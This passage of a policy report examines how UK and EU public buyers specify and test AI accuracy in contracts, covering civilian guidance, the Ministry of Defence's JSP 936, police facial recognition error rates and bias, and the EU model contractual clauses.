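The phrase "accuracy, robustness and credibility" in the note refers to suppliers' tenders, not to the behaviour of the AI systems being bought. A bid written with an LLM's help may include an invented past project or reference, so officials may want to ask for clarification, visit the supplier or request a presentation.

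The note offers three sample questions for tenders. Two are yes-or-no questions about whether the supplier used AI to prepare the bid and whether it checked the result for accuracy. The third is about whether the supplier's products or services use AI, and how. Officials should not score any of them. A company selling a benefits chatbot could tick "yes" and describe its model in two sentences without disclosing how often the chatbot's answers are wrong. Buyers may add and score their own questions if the tender documents explain the scoring.

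The third question is most useful when AI is a feature of another product. The note gives the example of a video-conferencing system that also transcribes meetings. It advises the buyer to consider whether the supplier will train models on the recordings, but doesn't mention the accuracy of the transcripts.

### Advice on testing

The UK Government's 2020 guidelines tell buyers to describe their problem and let suppliers propose the solution. This resembles the American preference for specifying results. The problem statement should include the "required performance", so a department could ask for correct answers to 95% of questions about a grant. But the advice on judging bids lists "defining acceptable model performance" among the good practices that suppliers can demonstrate, and a bidder could do that by setting itself an easy target.

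The guidelines also tell buyers to agree with the supplier how to monitor the model after launch, and to consider requiring independent audits. They don't specify how often to test, who pays, or what result counts as a failure. They warn buyers not to expect a "fully detailed and definite plan" from bidders, because the system will change during the project. That is realistic for a system built to order, but a department that subscribes to a finished chatbot can expect firmer figures, because the supplier can run the product on test questions before bidding.

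The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) advises teams to measure the accuracy of a model's outputs, test the system on rare and extreme events, and record how it behaves under red-teaming. It also advises them to test a chatbot fully before launch and check it regularly afterwards, because nobody can review its answers in real time.

Little of this advice appears in the chapter on buying, which lists 12 things to do when drafting requirements. They include stating the problem, allowing for hidden costs and considering who will own new software, but not setting an accuracy threshold or an acceptance test. Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer's Guidance*, a short guide from what was then the government's central purchasing body, has practically the same list. An official who worked only from the list could write a thorough tender that never stated how often the chatbot may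 be wrong. The Playbook advises technical and commercial staff to work together from the start, and this is a good reason to do so, because a colleague who had read the chapter on robustness might notice the omission.

Crown Commercial Service became part of the new Government Commercial Agency on 1 April 2026 (Government Commercial Function, 2026). The agency still offers *Buyer's guidance* on AI under the old title. Its *Artificial intelligence solutions* page directs buyers to a catalogue of approved AI suppliers and eight other purchasing agreements, so the list of 12 points may still shape many tenders.

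A separate testing framework for government teams, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is closer to what a buyer needs. It covers generative AI and agents, and the amount of testing depends on a system's impact. But departments are only "encouraged" to use it as a baseline.

### Where departments have to answer for a purchase

*The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook* (2023) applies to central government on a "comply or explain" basis, so civilian departments have to justify departures from it. The Cabinet Office also has controls on projects above £20 million. The playbook's passage on AI mostly helps departments work out whether they are buying a trained model, the algorithm behind it, or the data. It also notes that a model may stay the same while the data it handles changes. For example, a fraud-detection model trained on last year's claims could miss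 new kinds of fraud this year. But the passage sets no test or threshold that a department would have to meet or explain not meeting.

A lower spending limit probably matters more for chatbots. According to the AI Playbook, departments must put digital spending above £100,000 through an assurance board if the public will use the system, and above £1 million otherwise. A board could withhold approval until the team showed it test results. But each organisation sets its own process, so one board may ask for an error rate while another asks only for a budget.

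Central departments and certain arm's-length bodies must also use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which they publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. The government encourages other public bodies to follow it. A department that bought its tool may not know enough to fill in the record, so the Playbook suggests contracts that require suppliers to provide the information. Researchers and journalists can learn from the published record about a tool they had never heard of. But the standard requires only a document, so a department could meet it by accurately describing a poor system.

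### A published order

Some buyers may write better terms than the guidance suggests. Contracts Finder, the government's online register of contracts, has an order form for a six-month purchase, starting on 28 February 2022, under the central AI purchasing system. A second form has the same dates and may record the same purchase. The forms show how the standard paperwork works, but they came up in a keyword search, so they don't show what British buyers usually agree to.

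The order includes a standard schedule called "Implementation Plan and Testing", where the buyer can set out an acceptance test. It also has a schedule for the supplier's tender, which is one way to hold a supplier to the promises in its bid. The entry under "Order special terms" is "Not Applicable".

Buyers use the same schedule for many products, so each buyer has to add its own accuracy figure to the description of the deliverables or to a test plan.

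### The Ministry of Defence's directive

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. It covers AI that identifies objects in surveillance images as well as LLMs used in human resources. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk.

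| | Civilian guidance | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Teams should measure accuracy | Teams must define targets and demonstrate that the AI meets them |
| Who produces evidence | Mostly left to the buyer and supplier to agree | The project team, with evidence from suppliers |
| Who signs off | An assurance board, above a spending limit | Officials whose seniority depends on the risk, or ministers |
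| When to renew the evidence | Ongoing testing, at no set interval | After each update, plus an annual statement from each main branch |
| Accuracy figures | None | None |

JSP 936 requires performance targets that fit the setting where the AI will operate. The team must show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces staff or older software, the team must also consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. Suppose clerks send 4% of repair requests to the wrong depot. The ministry could require a model to do no worse overall, a standard the directive calls "Globally At Least Equivalent". The clerks' error rate then becomes the buyer's threshold. A civilian department replacing a call centre could use the same method if it knows how often the call centre is wrong.

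Testing must cover the conditions in which the team intends to use the system, including realistic edge cases. The team must also show that the system behaves safely on inputs outside those conditions. A separate team verifies the model on data that the developers did not use. This data serves the same purpose as the hidden test sets that the White House budget office requires for independent evaluations.

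Approval depends on a five-level risk rating. The branch that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks, while major ones need oversight from across the department. The most serious go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Teams calculate the rating assuming their safeguards work, so good safeguards can lower the level of approval a project needs. But a team that overrates its safeguards may send a dangerous project to an official who is too junior.

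When a team updates a model, it must test the old behaviours as well as the new ones, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well. The team must also monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. Each year, the boards of the ministry's main branches must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a statement of ethical assurance. Auditable evidence must support these statements, which makes them considerably more useful than a supplier's signature alone. However, each statement covers a whole branch, and the directive sets no fixed date for retesting an individual system.

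The directive is also less strict than its wording suggests. Its cover note describes it as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### Getting the directive into contracts

JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff and affects a supplier only through the contract. In a written answer to Parliament, *Defence: Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI developed within the ministry. The directive says teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence. A supplier that builds on someone else's software must also argue convincingly that this hasn't undermined confidence in the product. The ministry's guidance for industry covers system cards, and the law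 firm Burges Salmon advises suppliers that evidence about the whole system therefore matters, as well as the model's scores.

But the ministry has not yet turned its duty to monitor AI into "concrete contractual terms", according to Di Cooke's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. This could leave the ministry unable to follow its own directive. For example, if a contract doesn't require the supplier to announce updates, the ministry may not know when to retest. Cooke also points out that the ministry's standard intellectual property terms cover patents, designs and technical documents, and were not designed for training data or model weights.

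Cooke proposes that contracts specify what will trigger a decision about retraining and who will make it. Triggers could include incident reports from operators or signs of declining performance, such as two consecutive monthly scores below 92%. Routine updates would go through a quicker check than major changes, so that suppliers didn't have to repeat every test each time they refreshed the data. Cooke also wants the ministry to publish the minimum evidence it expects at each risk level. This may be the most valuable of the proposals, because JSP 936 currently requires evidence "commensurate" with the risk but doesn't specify how much is enough.

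The ministry is also trying to buy faster. In April 2026 it opened a three-month procurement route for software and AI. It had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. Three months could be long enough to test a chatbot if the ministry has the test questions ready and somewhere to run them. It has started to build a facility for this, the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under attack. But Cooke writes that the Arena is not permanent, and the ministry has not defined how to use its results for monitoring after the purchase.

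Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow also expect the directive to be hard to apply. They reviewed its requirements and identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026). They concluded that the directive provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

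### Whether officials can judge the evidence

A 2025 inquiry by Parliament's Defence Committee found that the Ministry of Defence had a shortage of AI staff and that those it had were having limited influence on decisions about what to buy, CSIS reports. When the ministry issued JSP 936, it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. It has since had each of its component organisations nominate a senior officer for responsible AI, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), and has developed a training package called "How to buy AI".

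Civilian buyers need similar skills. The UK Government's 2020 guidelines suggest seven specialist roles for an AI project, including a data scientist and a security architect, though a project may not need all of them at the start. Teams without the expertise could consult professional networks across government. A large department can probably find this expertise, but a small agency buying its first chatbot may have to ask the supplier to explain the supplier's own test results.

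### Hiring outside assessors

The government hopes independent firms will do some of this checking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a roadmap for "trusted third-party AI assurance", in which specialists who neither made nor bought a system assess it. According to CSIS, the roadmap sets out a phased route to professional certification, supported by an £11 million innovation fund. A new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory will cost another £10.5 million.

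*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and focus groups. According to a summary by techUK, the technology trade association, a range of factors still limit both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them. Low demand probably limits supply, because if tenders don't ask for independent test results, AI suppliers have little reason to pay for them, and few firms will train people to produce them.

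The science department has also worked on a cheaper option, a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials. In February 2025 the department planned to build the tool into government purchasing frameworks, with baseline requirements for companies that sell AI to the state. But the tool covers how a company manages AI, and a company that manages it well can still sell a chatbot that misstates the benefit rules.

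Outside assessors could measure that directly, but the department would still have to set the pass mark. Cooke recommends that the Ministry of Defence buy testing and monitoring itself, separately from the AI system. The assessor would then have less reason to please the supplier, but the ministry would have to pay for the work.

### Guidance or binding clauses

There is a good case for keeping the guidance flexible. An accuracy figure that suits a benefits chatbot would be wrong for a police face-matching system. Strict rules can also deter small suppliers, as the 2020 guidelines warn. A start-up may not bid for a £50,000 contract if it has to commission an independent audit first. Rules also go out of date quickly. The 2020 guidelines came out before most officials had heard of LLMs.

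These objections are strong against a single national accuracy figure, but much weaker against requiring each department to set its own. The government could add this requirement to the "comply or explain" system it already has for digital projects. A contract for a public-facing AI system would have to define the required behaviour, set a threshold, name the tester and state what happens if the system fails. A department that left any of these out would have to explain why in writing.

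Binding clauses would help inexperienced buyers most. An official who has never negotiated an AI contract can fill in the error rate in a standard clause, but would get little from advice to "consider" an audit. Suppliers would also benefit, because they could prepare one set of evidence for many departments. The EU already has a contract template for high-risk AI.

A department in a hurry might still copy its figure from the supplier's brochure, so officials would need help from people who understand testing, whatever the clause required. But an auditor or a losing bidder could at least challenge a weak figure in a published contract.

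## Police facial recognition in the UK

Police can specify a face-matching system much more precisely than a benefits office can specify a chatbot. If the person in a picture is in the police database, the software should find them, and if not, it should return no match. A tester who knows who is in each picture can count the errors without interpreting an answer.

UK police use facial recognition mainly in two ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Retrospective facial recognition compares a still image, for example from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with photos that police took of people in custody. In 2024 police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces live and used retrospective facial recognition 252,798 times, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

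### Two error rates and a threshold

The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The match threshold is the score that a pair must exceed to count as a possible match. Testers then measure two rates:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody anyway.

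Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The table applies results from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) to 1,000 searches of each kind. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which police used to search the Police National Database.

| Match threshold | People found, out of 1,000 in the database | People missed | Searches with a false match, out of 1,000 for people not in the database |
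|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 326 |

If police lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, they would find 16 more people, but 25 more searches would return a false match. At 0.70, they would find only eight more people than at 0.80, and almost a third of the searches for people not in the database would return a false match.

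A tender therefore has to set both rates at the same threshold. Suppose one clause required the software to find at least 99% of people, and another allowed false matches in at most 0.5% of searches. Cognitec's software could meet the first clause at a threshold of 0.80 and the second at 0.85, so a supplier could truthfully advertise each figure separately, but the software doesn't meet both clauses at any threshold in the table.

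### The 2023 test of live recognition

The laboratory had tested live recognition three years earlier with NEC's NeoFace software, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both used. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how 405 volunteers and hired extras walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after each walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when.

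The testers later replayed the video twice. They counted correct identifications using a watchlist that included the participants' photos, and false alerts using about 178,000 custody photos of other people. They made the second list about 20 times the size of any watchlist police had used because a shorter one would have produced too few false alerts to measure. They then estimated the number of false alerts for watchlists of realistic size, assuming that a list a tenth as long produces about a tenth as many.

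The software recognised participants on 89% of their walks at its default threshold of 0.60. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, about 1 in 6,000 passers-by who were not on the list would trigger a false alert, and with a list of 1,000, about 1 in 60,000. An earlier version had recognised participants on 72% of their walks and given false alerts for about 1 in 1,000 passers-by. The four London deployments each saw an estimated 24,000 to 38,000 people walk towards the cameras, so a rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean about four to six false alerts a day.

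At thresholds of 0.64 and above, the software made no false matches, even against the full 178,000 photos. At 0.60, it made too few to show a difference between ethnic groups. At 0.56, it falsely matched 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 white participants, although Black participants made only 29% of the walks. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible.

The study's definition of fair treatment is less convincing. The system counted as equitable if differences between groups were not statistically significant. At a match threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of walks and everyone else on about 90%. The p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the system passed. Testing fewer people would have made this standard easier to meet, because a gap would have been harder to distinguish from chance. A contract would do better to set the largest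 acceptable gap and the minimum number of people to test in each group.

Results from live use have since looked better than those from the test. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police used the 0.60 threshold, and 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST. The ten errors were about 0.5% of alerts but only 0.0003% of faces scanned, so it matters which percentage a supplier quotes. These figures leave out misses, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. Finding that out requires a test with people whose identities and movements the testers know.

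Good results in London also don't guarantee good results elsewhere. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### A shared test for every supplier

Before the 2022 trial, the two forces already knew from tests by NIST, the US standards institute, that NEC's algorithm performed well, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

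NIST runs the continuing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It tests developers' algorithms under the same conditions, on its own computers and with images it keeps private. It publishes each algorithm's error rates, so a buyer can compare suppliers before writing a tender. The buyer can also set a minimum score on a measure that bidders already know, without giving them the test images. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote and graded their own tests of political bias.

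This could be especially useful when many forces buy together. Biometric Update's *UK govt publishes $25M tender for live facial recognition* describes a four-year purchasing agreement worth up to £20 million, which went out to tender in December 2024. Small forces that use such an agreement are unlikely to have anyone who could design a test.

NIST tests an algorithm without the police force's cameras, watchlist or threshold. The version it tests may also differ from the one that police use. When the National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the current version was 5.9, and the company said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Long contracts make such differences more likely. A tender that the Home Office opened in 2017 for face-matching software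 allowed for a contract of up to eight years (Biometric Update's *Home Office plans to invest 6.4m to provide police with facial recognition*). A contract of that length needs a right to upgrades and a new test for each upgrade.

A good average can also hide large differences between groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites research on the system that performed best as of March 2025. In that research, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. That ratio doesn't show how common the errors are, since 358 times a tiny rate may still be small. A buyer should therefore set a maximum false positive rate for each group.

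### The Police National Database

Police have been able to search the national database by face since 2013. By late 2025 they were making about 25,000 searches a month among some 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. The Home Office's own checks in 2022 had found more false positives among women than men, but it did not commission that test until winter 2023.

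With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, and all of those candidates are wrong.

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Black women had a rate of 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but a gap opened in correct identifications. The software found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

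A false match mainly affects someone already in the database, who may come under suspicion for resembling the person in the picture. Who is falsely matched depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory found that this can affect the ethnic balance of the results more than the software's own bias does.

These rates come from searches of about 180,000 photos, roughly a hundredth of the real database. If Mansfield's scaling rule held, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20% in a search of all 19 million photos. The true figure could be quite different, because the rule is an approximation for low rates and the real database has a different mix of faces. But a clause that sets a false positive rate without stating the size of the database omits a factor that could change the rate a hundredfold.

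### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), reported from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

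The forces' complaint has some merit, because a possible match is only a lead, and detectives investigating a murder may be willing to check 50 wrong faces to find the right one. But the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads they lost. On the laboratory's clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7 correct matches in every 100. Either most of the matches that disappeared were false, or blurry CCTV images score so much lower that a strict threshold removes many correct matches too. To find out which, the police needed to test the system on real CCTV images of people whose identities they knew.

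The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about it only the week before and was disappointed not to have been told earlier, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office said the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", a mild description of a setting at which the false positive rate for Black people is more than 100 times that for white people.

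The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between ethnic groups were large.

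By the time the report came out, the police had reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and said it had already bought replacement software. Its account mentions no claim against Cognitec. It isn't clear that the Home Office could have made one, because the police chose the threshold and could have had far fewer false matches by raising it.

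### Choosing a replacement

The Home Office bought the new software, made by Idemia, in a way that other AI buyers could copy. It held an open competition and judged bidders partly on how well their algorithms performed in its own test environment, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test. The summary doesn't give the minimum score, if there was one, or how much weight the test had relative to price.

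The National Physical Laboratory then tested the winner. At thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's, the software found everyone it should have found and made no false matches. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, it found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people, according to the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

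The Home Office said it would recommend settings for the new service after the purchase, using this test and other evidence. Waiting for evidence is sensible, but police may later change the settings nationally as "a matter of operational policy". They could therefore buy software that performs equally well for all groups in the laboratory and then run it at a threshold where it doesn't. A supplier can promise error rates only at a stated threshold, so a contract with the supplier can't prevent this. The buyer would have to bind itself, for instance by publishing the threshold and allowing changes only after assessing the effect on each group.

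The service has also been delayed. According to a 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's register of tenders, a first version was due that spring. In December 2025 the Home Office was planning to begin operational testing early in 2026. Asked in a parliamentary question in March 2026 when forces would get the Idemia algorithm, the minister, Sarah Jones, referred to the inspection, which was to examine whether searches had led to wrongful arrests (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026)).

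### Test photos and street photos

The test photos were easy to match, which makes Idemia's perfect score less reassuring. The laboratory used the pictures it had taken of volunteers in 2022. If a photo was out of focus or the person's eyes were shut, the photographer usually took another. The pictures were also taken within a day or two of the custody-style photos they had to match. Police often have to match a dark doorbell video to a custody photo taken years earlier.

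Mansfield pointed this out in 2023 and suggested two inexpensive improvements. Testers could blur and shrink the existing photos in controlled steps to see when the software begins to fail. They could also use custody photos of the same people taken years apart to measure the effect of ageing. But in 2025 the laboratory used the same set of clear photos for both Cognitec and Idemia, and National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 dataset for another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4.

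Reusing the photos makes results for different products comparable. But with no threshold, both NEC's and Idemia's software ranked the right person first every time, so this part of the test can no longer distinguish between the best products and would need harder photos to do so.

A clause for the next purchase could require the software, at one stated threshold, to find at least 90% of people in a set of CCTV-quality images. At the same threshold, and against a database of realistic size, it could allow false matches in at most 1% of searches overall and 2% for any listed group. An independent laboratory would test the delivered version and every upgrade. These figures are illustrative, and a buyer could set real ones after trying a few products. International standards for biometric testing already cover how to calculate the rates, so both sides could agree on the method in advance.

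### What officers do with a match

The laboratory tested the software without the officers who check its results, although the Home Office relies heavily on those officers. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews any match, and both must look for other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

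In November 2026, according to CaraComp's summary, the police inspectorate found that some officers relied too much on possible matches without making enough checks, and that police did not always record their searches. If records are missing, the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that none happened. Possible matches are also hard to check, because the software picks out the people in the database who look most like the suspect.

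The inspectors counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. When police searched the national database with the stricter threshold, 14% of searches did. The difference suggests that police had not gone back to the stricter threshold, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same systems.

The effect of live facial recognition also depends on how officers respond to an alert. Cameras in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. The error rate counts this as one false alert, however long the stop lasts. A buyer could test officers' responses too, by inserting known false matches into their ordinary work and counting how many they reject.

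The government plans to put police use of facial recognition under a new law. An independent body would monitor compliance and have powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). If those powers cover match thresholds, the body could stop police from quietly lowering a threshold after buying a system, which a contract with the supplier can't do.

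## The EU's model contract clauses for high-risk AI

The European Union's model contract clauses have to suit buyers of many different systems, so they leave each buyer to fill in the accuracy it requires. A police force buying face-matching software, for example, can specify error rates because every search has a right answer. A buyer that fills in the accuracy it requires gets a firmer promise than it would under the American clauses.

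### From Amsterdam to a European template

Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithmic systems in 2018. Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken used them as the basis for a European draft, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The European Commission's industry department and a group of large public buyers also contributed, according to Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*. A Commission-supported community of public buyers published the clauses on 29 September 2023. It later revised them to match the June 2024 AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

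The European Commission's revised clauses for high-risk systems are the *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The disclaimer describes the text as "a working document in progress" that does not reflect the Commission's official position. According to the law firm Cooley's guide, *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, the clauses are optional and bind a supplier only if the contract includes them.

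A buyer attaches the clauses to its main contract, which has to cover acceptance, payment and liability because the clauses don't. Inexperienced buyers can easily overlook the lack of acceptance terms. Under the clauses, delivery happens when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions and is ready for use. A buyer that wants to run its own acceptance test before paying has to write that test into the main contract.

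### What the supplier must do

Suppose a city buys a system that decides who gets a heating grant. Under the clauses, the supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before delivery, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must also test the system before delivery, in the city's own environment if the city asks. The city should ask, because real applications may be messier than the supplier's test data.

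The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The 2023 version had no such rule, and adding it is an improvement because a supplier can no longer choose a pass mark to fit the results. But the clause doesn't specify who sets the thresholds. The supplier runs the tests, so it will probably set the thresholds too unless the contract names somebody else.

The clause also omits the sample size for the test. If the pass mark were 95% on a sample of 400 applications, a system that is right exactly 95% of the time would fail more than four in ten such tests by chance, while one that is right 93% of the time would pass about one in 15. A larger sample would make it less likely that a system clearly above the mark fails or that one clearly below it passes, but the parties need to agree on the sample size beforehand.

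The supplier must provide technical documentation that lets the city or a third party assess whether the system complies. This includes the test procedures, the metrics, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. The 2025 version of the clauses also requires an explanation of why the metrics are appropriate. Most vendors disclosed far less on the GovAI Coalition's form. But the city receives the documentation only on delivery, after signing the contract, so it would be wise to ask bidders for the test reports earlier.

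The system must also keep automatic logs, which the supplier stores and gives to the city when the contract ends. Real-time access to the logs is optional, so a city that wants to check individual decisions as they happen has to select it.

Under Article 9, the system must meet all these requirements from delivery until the end of the contract. The supplier "ensures" that the system is accurate, whereas the US General Services Administration's contractors need only make reasonable efforts. A city that has set a maximum error rate can therefore prove a breach by showing only that the system exceeded it.

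### The blank annexes

Article 8 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in all four. The clauses don't define "appropriate" or "accuracy". The accuracy figures belong in Annex G, which contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

Article 8 refers to Annex G for both the levels of accuracy and the metrics, but the annex requires only the levels. A buyer could therefore complete the annex and still write a poor requirement. For example, a city might write "95%" without specifying whether this applies to all applications or only to the ones the system refuses, and the supplier could then report whichever figure was higher.

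If the city leaves Annex G blank, it has only the word "appropriate" to enforce. The supplier must still state the expected accuracy in the instructions for use. The city could copy that figure into the annex, but the supplier would then have set the standard for its own product.

Annex H, on robustness, leaves the buyer to describe the measures the supplier must take, but gives more guidance. It requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. It also lists types of attack to defend against, such as corrupting the training data, tampering with components from other developers, and designing inputs to cause a mistake.

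The list would be a good starting point for a red team. But the annex requires protective measures without saying how well they must work, so a supplier could install every filter the city listed and still deliver a system that a crude attack defeats. The city could fix this by also specifying a set of attacks to test the system against and the maximum number that may succeed.

Neither annex covers honesty. An optional article requires the supplier to help the city explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected. The city can extend this duty to the source code and data sets. That could help a resident challenge a refusal, but it doesn't test whether an LLM's own account of its reasons is honest.

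### The supplier as judge

Article 2 requires the risks that remain after the supplier has reduced them to be at a level "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". The 2023 draft had "reasonably judged", which let a buyer argue that the supplier's judgement was unreasonable, but the 2025 version dropped "reasonably". A supplier that accepts a 10% rate of wrongful refusals is therefore harder to challenge under this article, although it would still breach a stricter limit in Annex G.

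The supplier also carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for finding out whether the system meets the requirements. It has three steps:

1. The supplier checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing and so on, follows the clauses.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the system complies.
3. It checks that it designed and developed the system as the documentation describes.

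None of these steps requires anyone to run the system. The documentation should include test results, so the assessment has some evidence behind it, but the same company produces the results, writes them up and decides whether they are good enough.

The supplier knows the system best, so it is reasonable for it to assess its own product before delivery. An outside assessment also costs money and takes time, which could keep small suppliers from bidding. But the city still needs a second check by someone who doesn't profit if the system passes.

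The supplier must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The 2023 definition covered any change after delivery that affected compliance or altered the system's intended purpose. The 2025 definition excludes changes that the supplier foresaw or planned in its first assessment. A supplier could list "periodic replacement of the underlying language model" as a planned change and argue that a new model needs no new assessment. The documentation must describe planned changes in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant, so the city should read that part closely. The city could also add a clause that treats any change of model as substantial.

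### What the buyer can audit

Article 20 gives the city its main way to check on the supplier. On request, the supplier must provide all the information needed to demonstrate compliance. The city may also audit the supplier once per calendar year, or in relation to a substantial modification, and can appoint an independent auditor. The supplier must explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises.

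The city then writes a report and may publish its conclusions, which could alert other buyers of the same product to faults. If the city finds a failure, it sets a reasonable deadline for the supplier to correct it. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The main contract and national law determine what the city can then claim.

A drafting flaw weakens this remedy. The supplier must correct defects when it fails to meet "the obligations under this article", but that article covers only audits. Read literally, the clause requires the supplier to fix a failure to cooperate with the auditor but not a failure to meet the accuracy level in Annex G. The drafters almost certainly meant all the clauses, because the audit covers all of them, but a supplier's lawyer could exploit the wording. The same phrase was in the 2023 draft. A buyer can fix the flaw by replacing "this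 article" with "these clauses".

The supplier must also take corrective action "immediately" whenever it has reason to think the system doesn't comply, including after a comment from the city. This duty covers accuracy, but it has no deadline in days, and breaching it doesn't automatically put the supplier in default.

The buyer pays the auditor, plus a reasonable fee for the supplier's own audit costs. If the audit finds a breach, the supplier loses its fee, but the buyer still has to pay the auditor. If the auditor charges €30,000 and the supplier's costs are €10,000, a clean audit costs the buyer €40,000 and one that finds a breach costs €30,000. A small city may therefore never use its right to audit. It could negotiate for the supplier to pay the whole bill after a serious breach, which would also give the supplier a stronger reason to test carefully.

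The audit right also doesn't clearly cover testing. The article lists information, interviews and site visits, but not the city's right to run its own test cases on the system. The city could argue that an audit of accuracy must include such tests. The US clause avoids this argument by expressly reserving the government's right to run automated tests on the deployed product.

### The light version

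The buyers' community also published a light version for AI that isn't high-risk under the AI Act. A system that decides who gets a grant would probably count as high-risk, while a chatbot that only explains the grant rules probably would not. The table compares the versions. Its high-risk columns are based on the contract texts, and its light column is based on Alex Wall's comparison for the Oregon State Bar.

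| | 2023 high-risk draft | 2025 high-risk version | 2025 light version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy levels | Buyer fills in Annex G | Buyer fills in Annex G | Buyer fills in Annex G |
| Quality management system | Optional | Included | Absent |
| Supplier's conformity assessment | Optional | Included | Absent |
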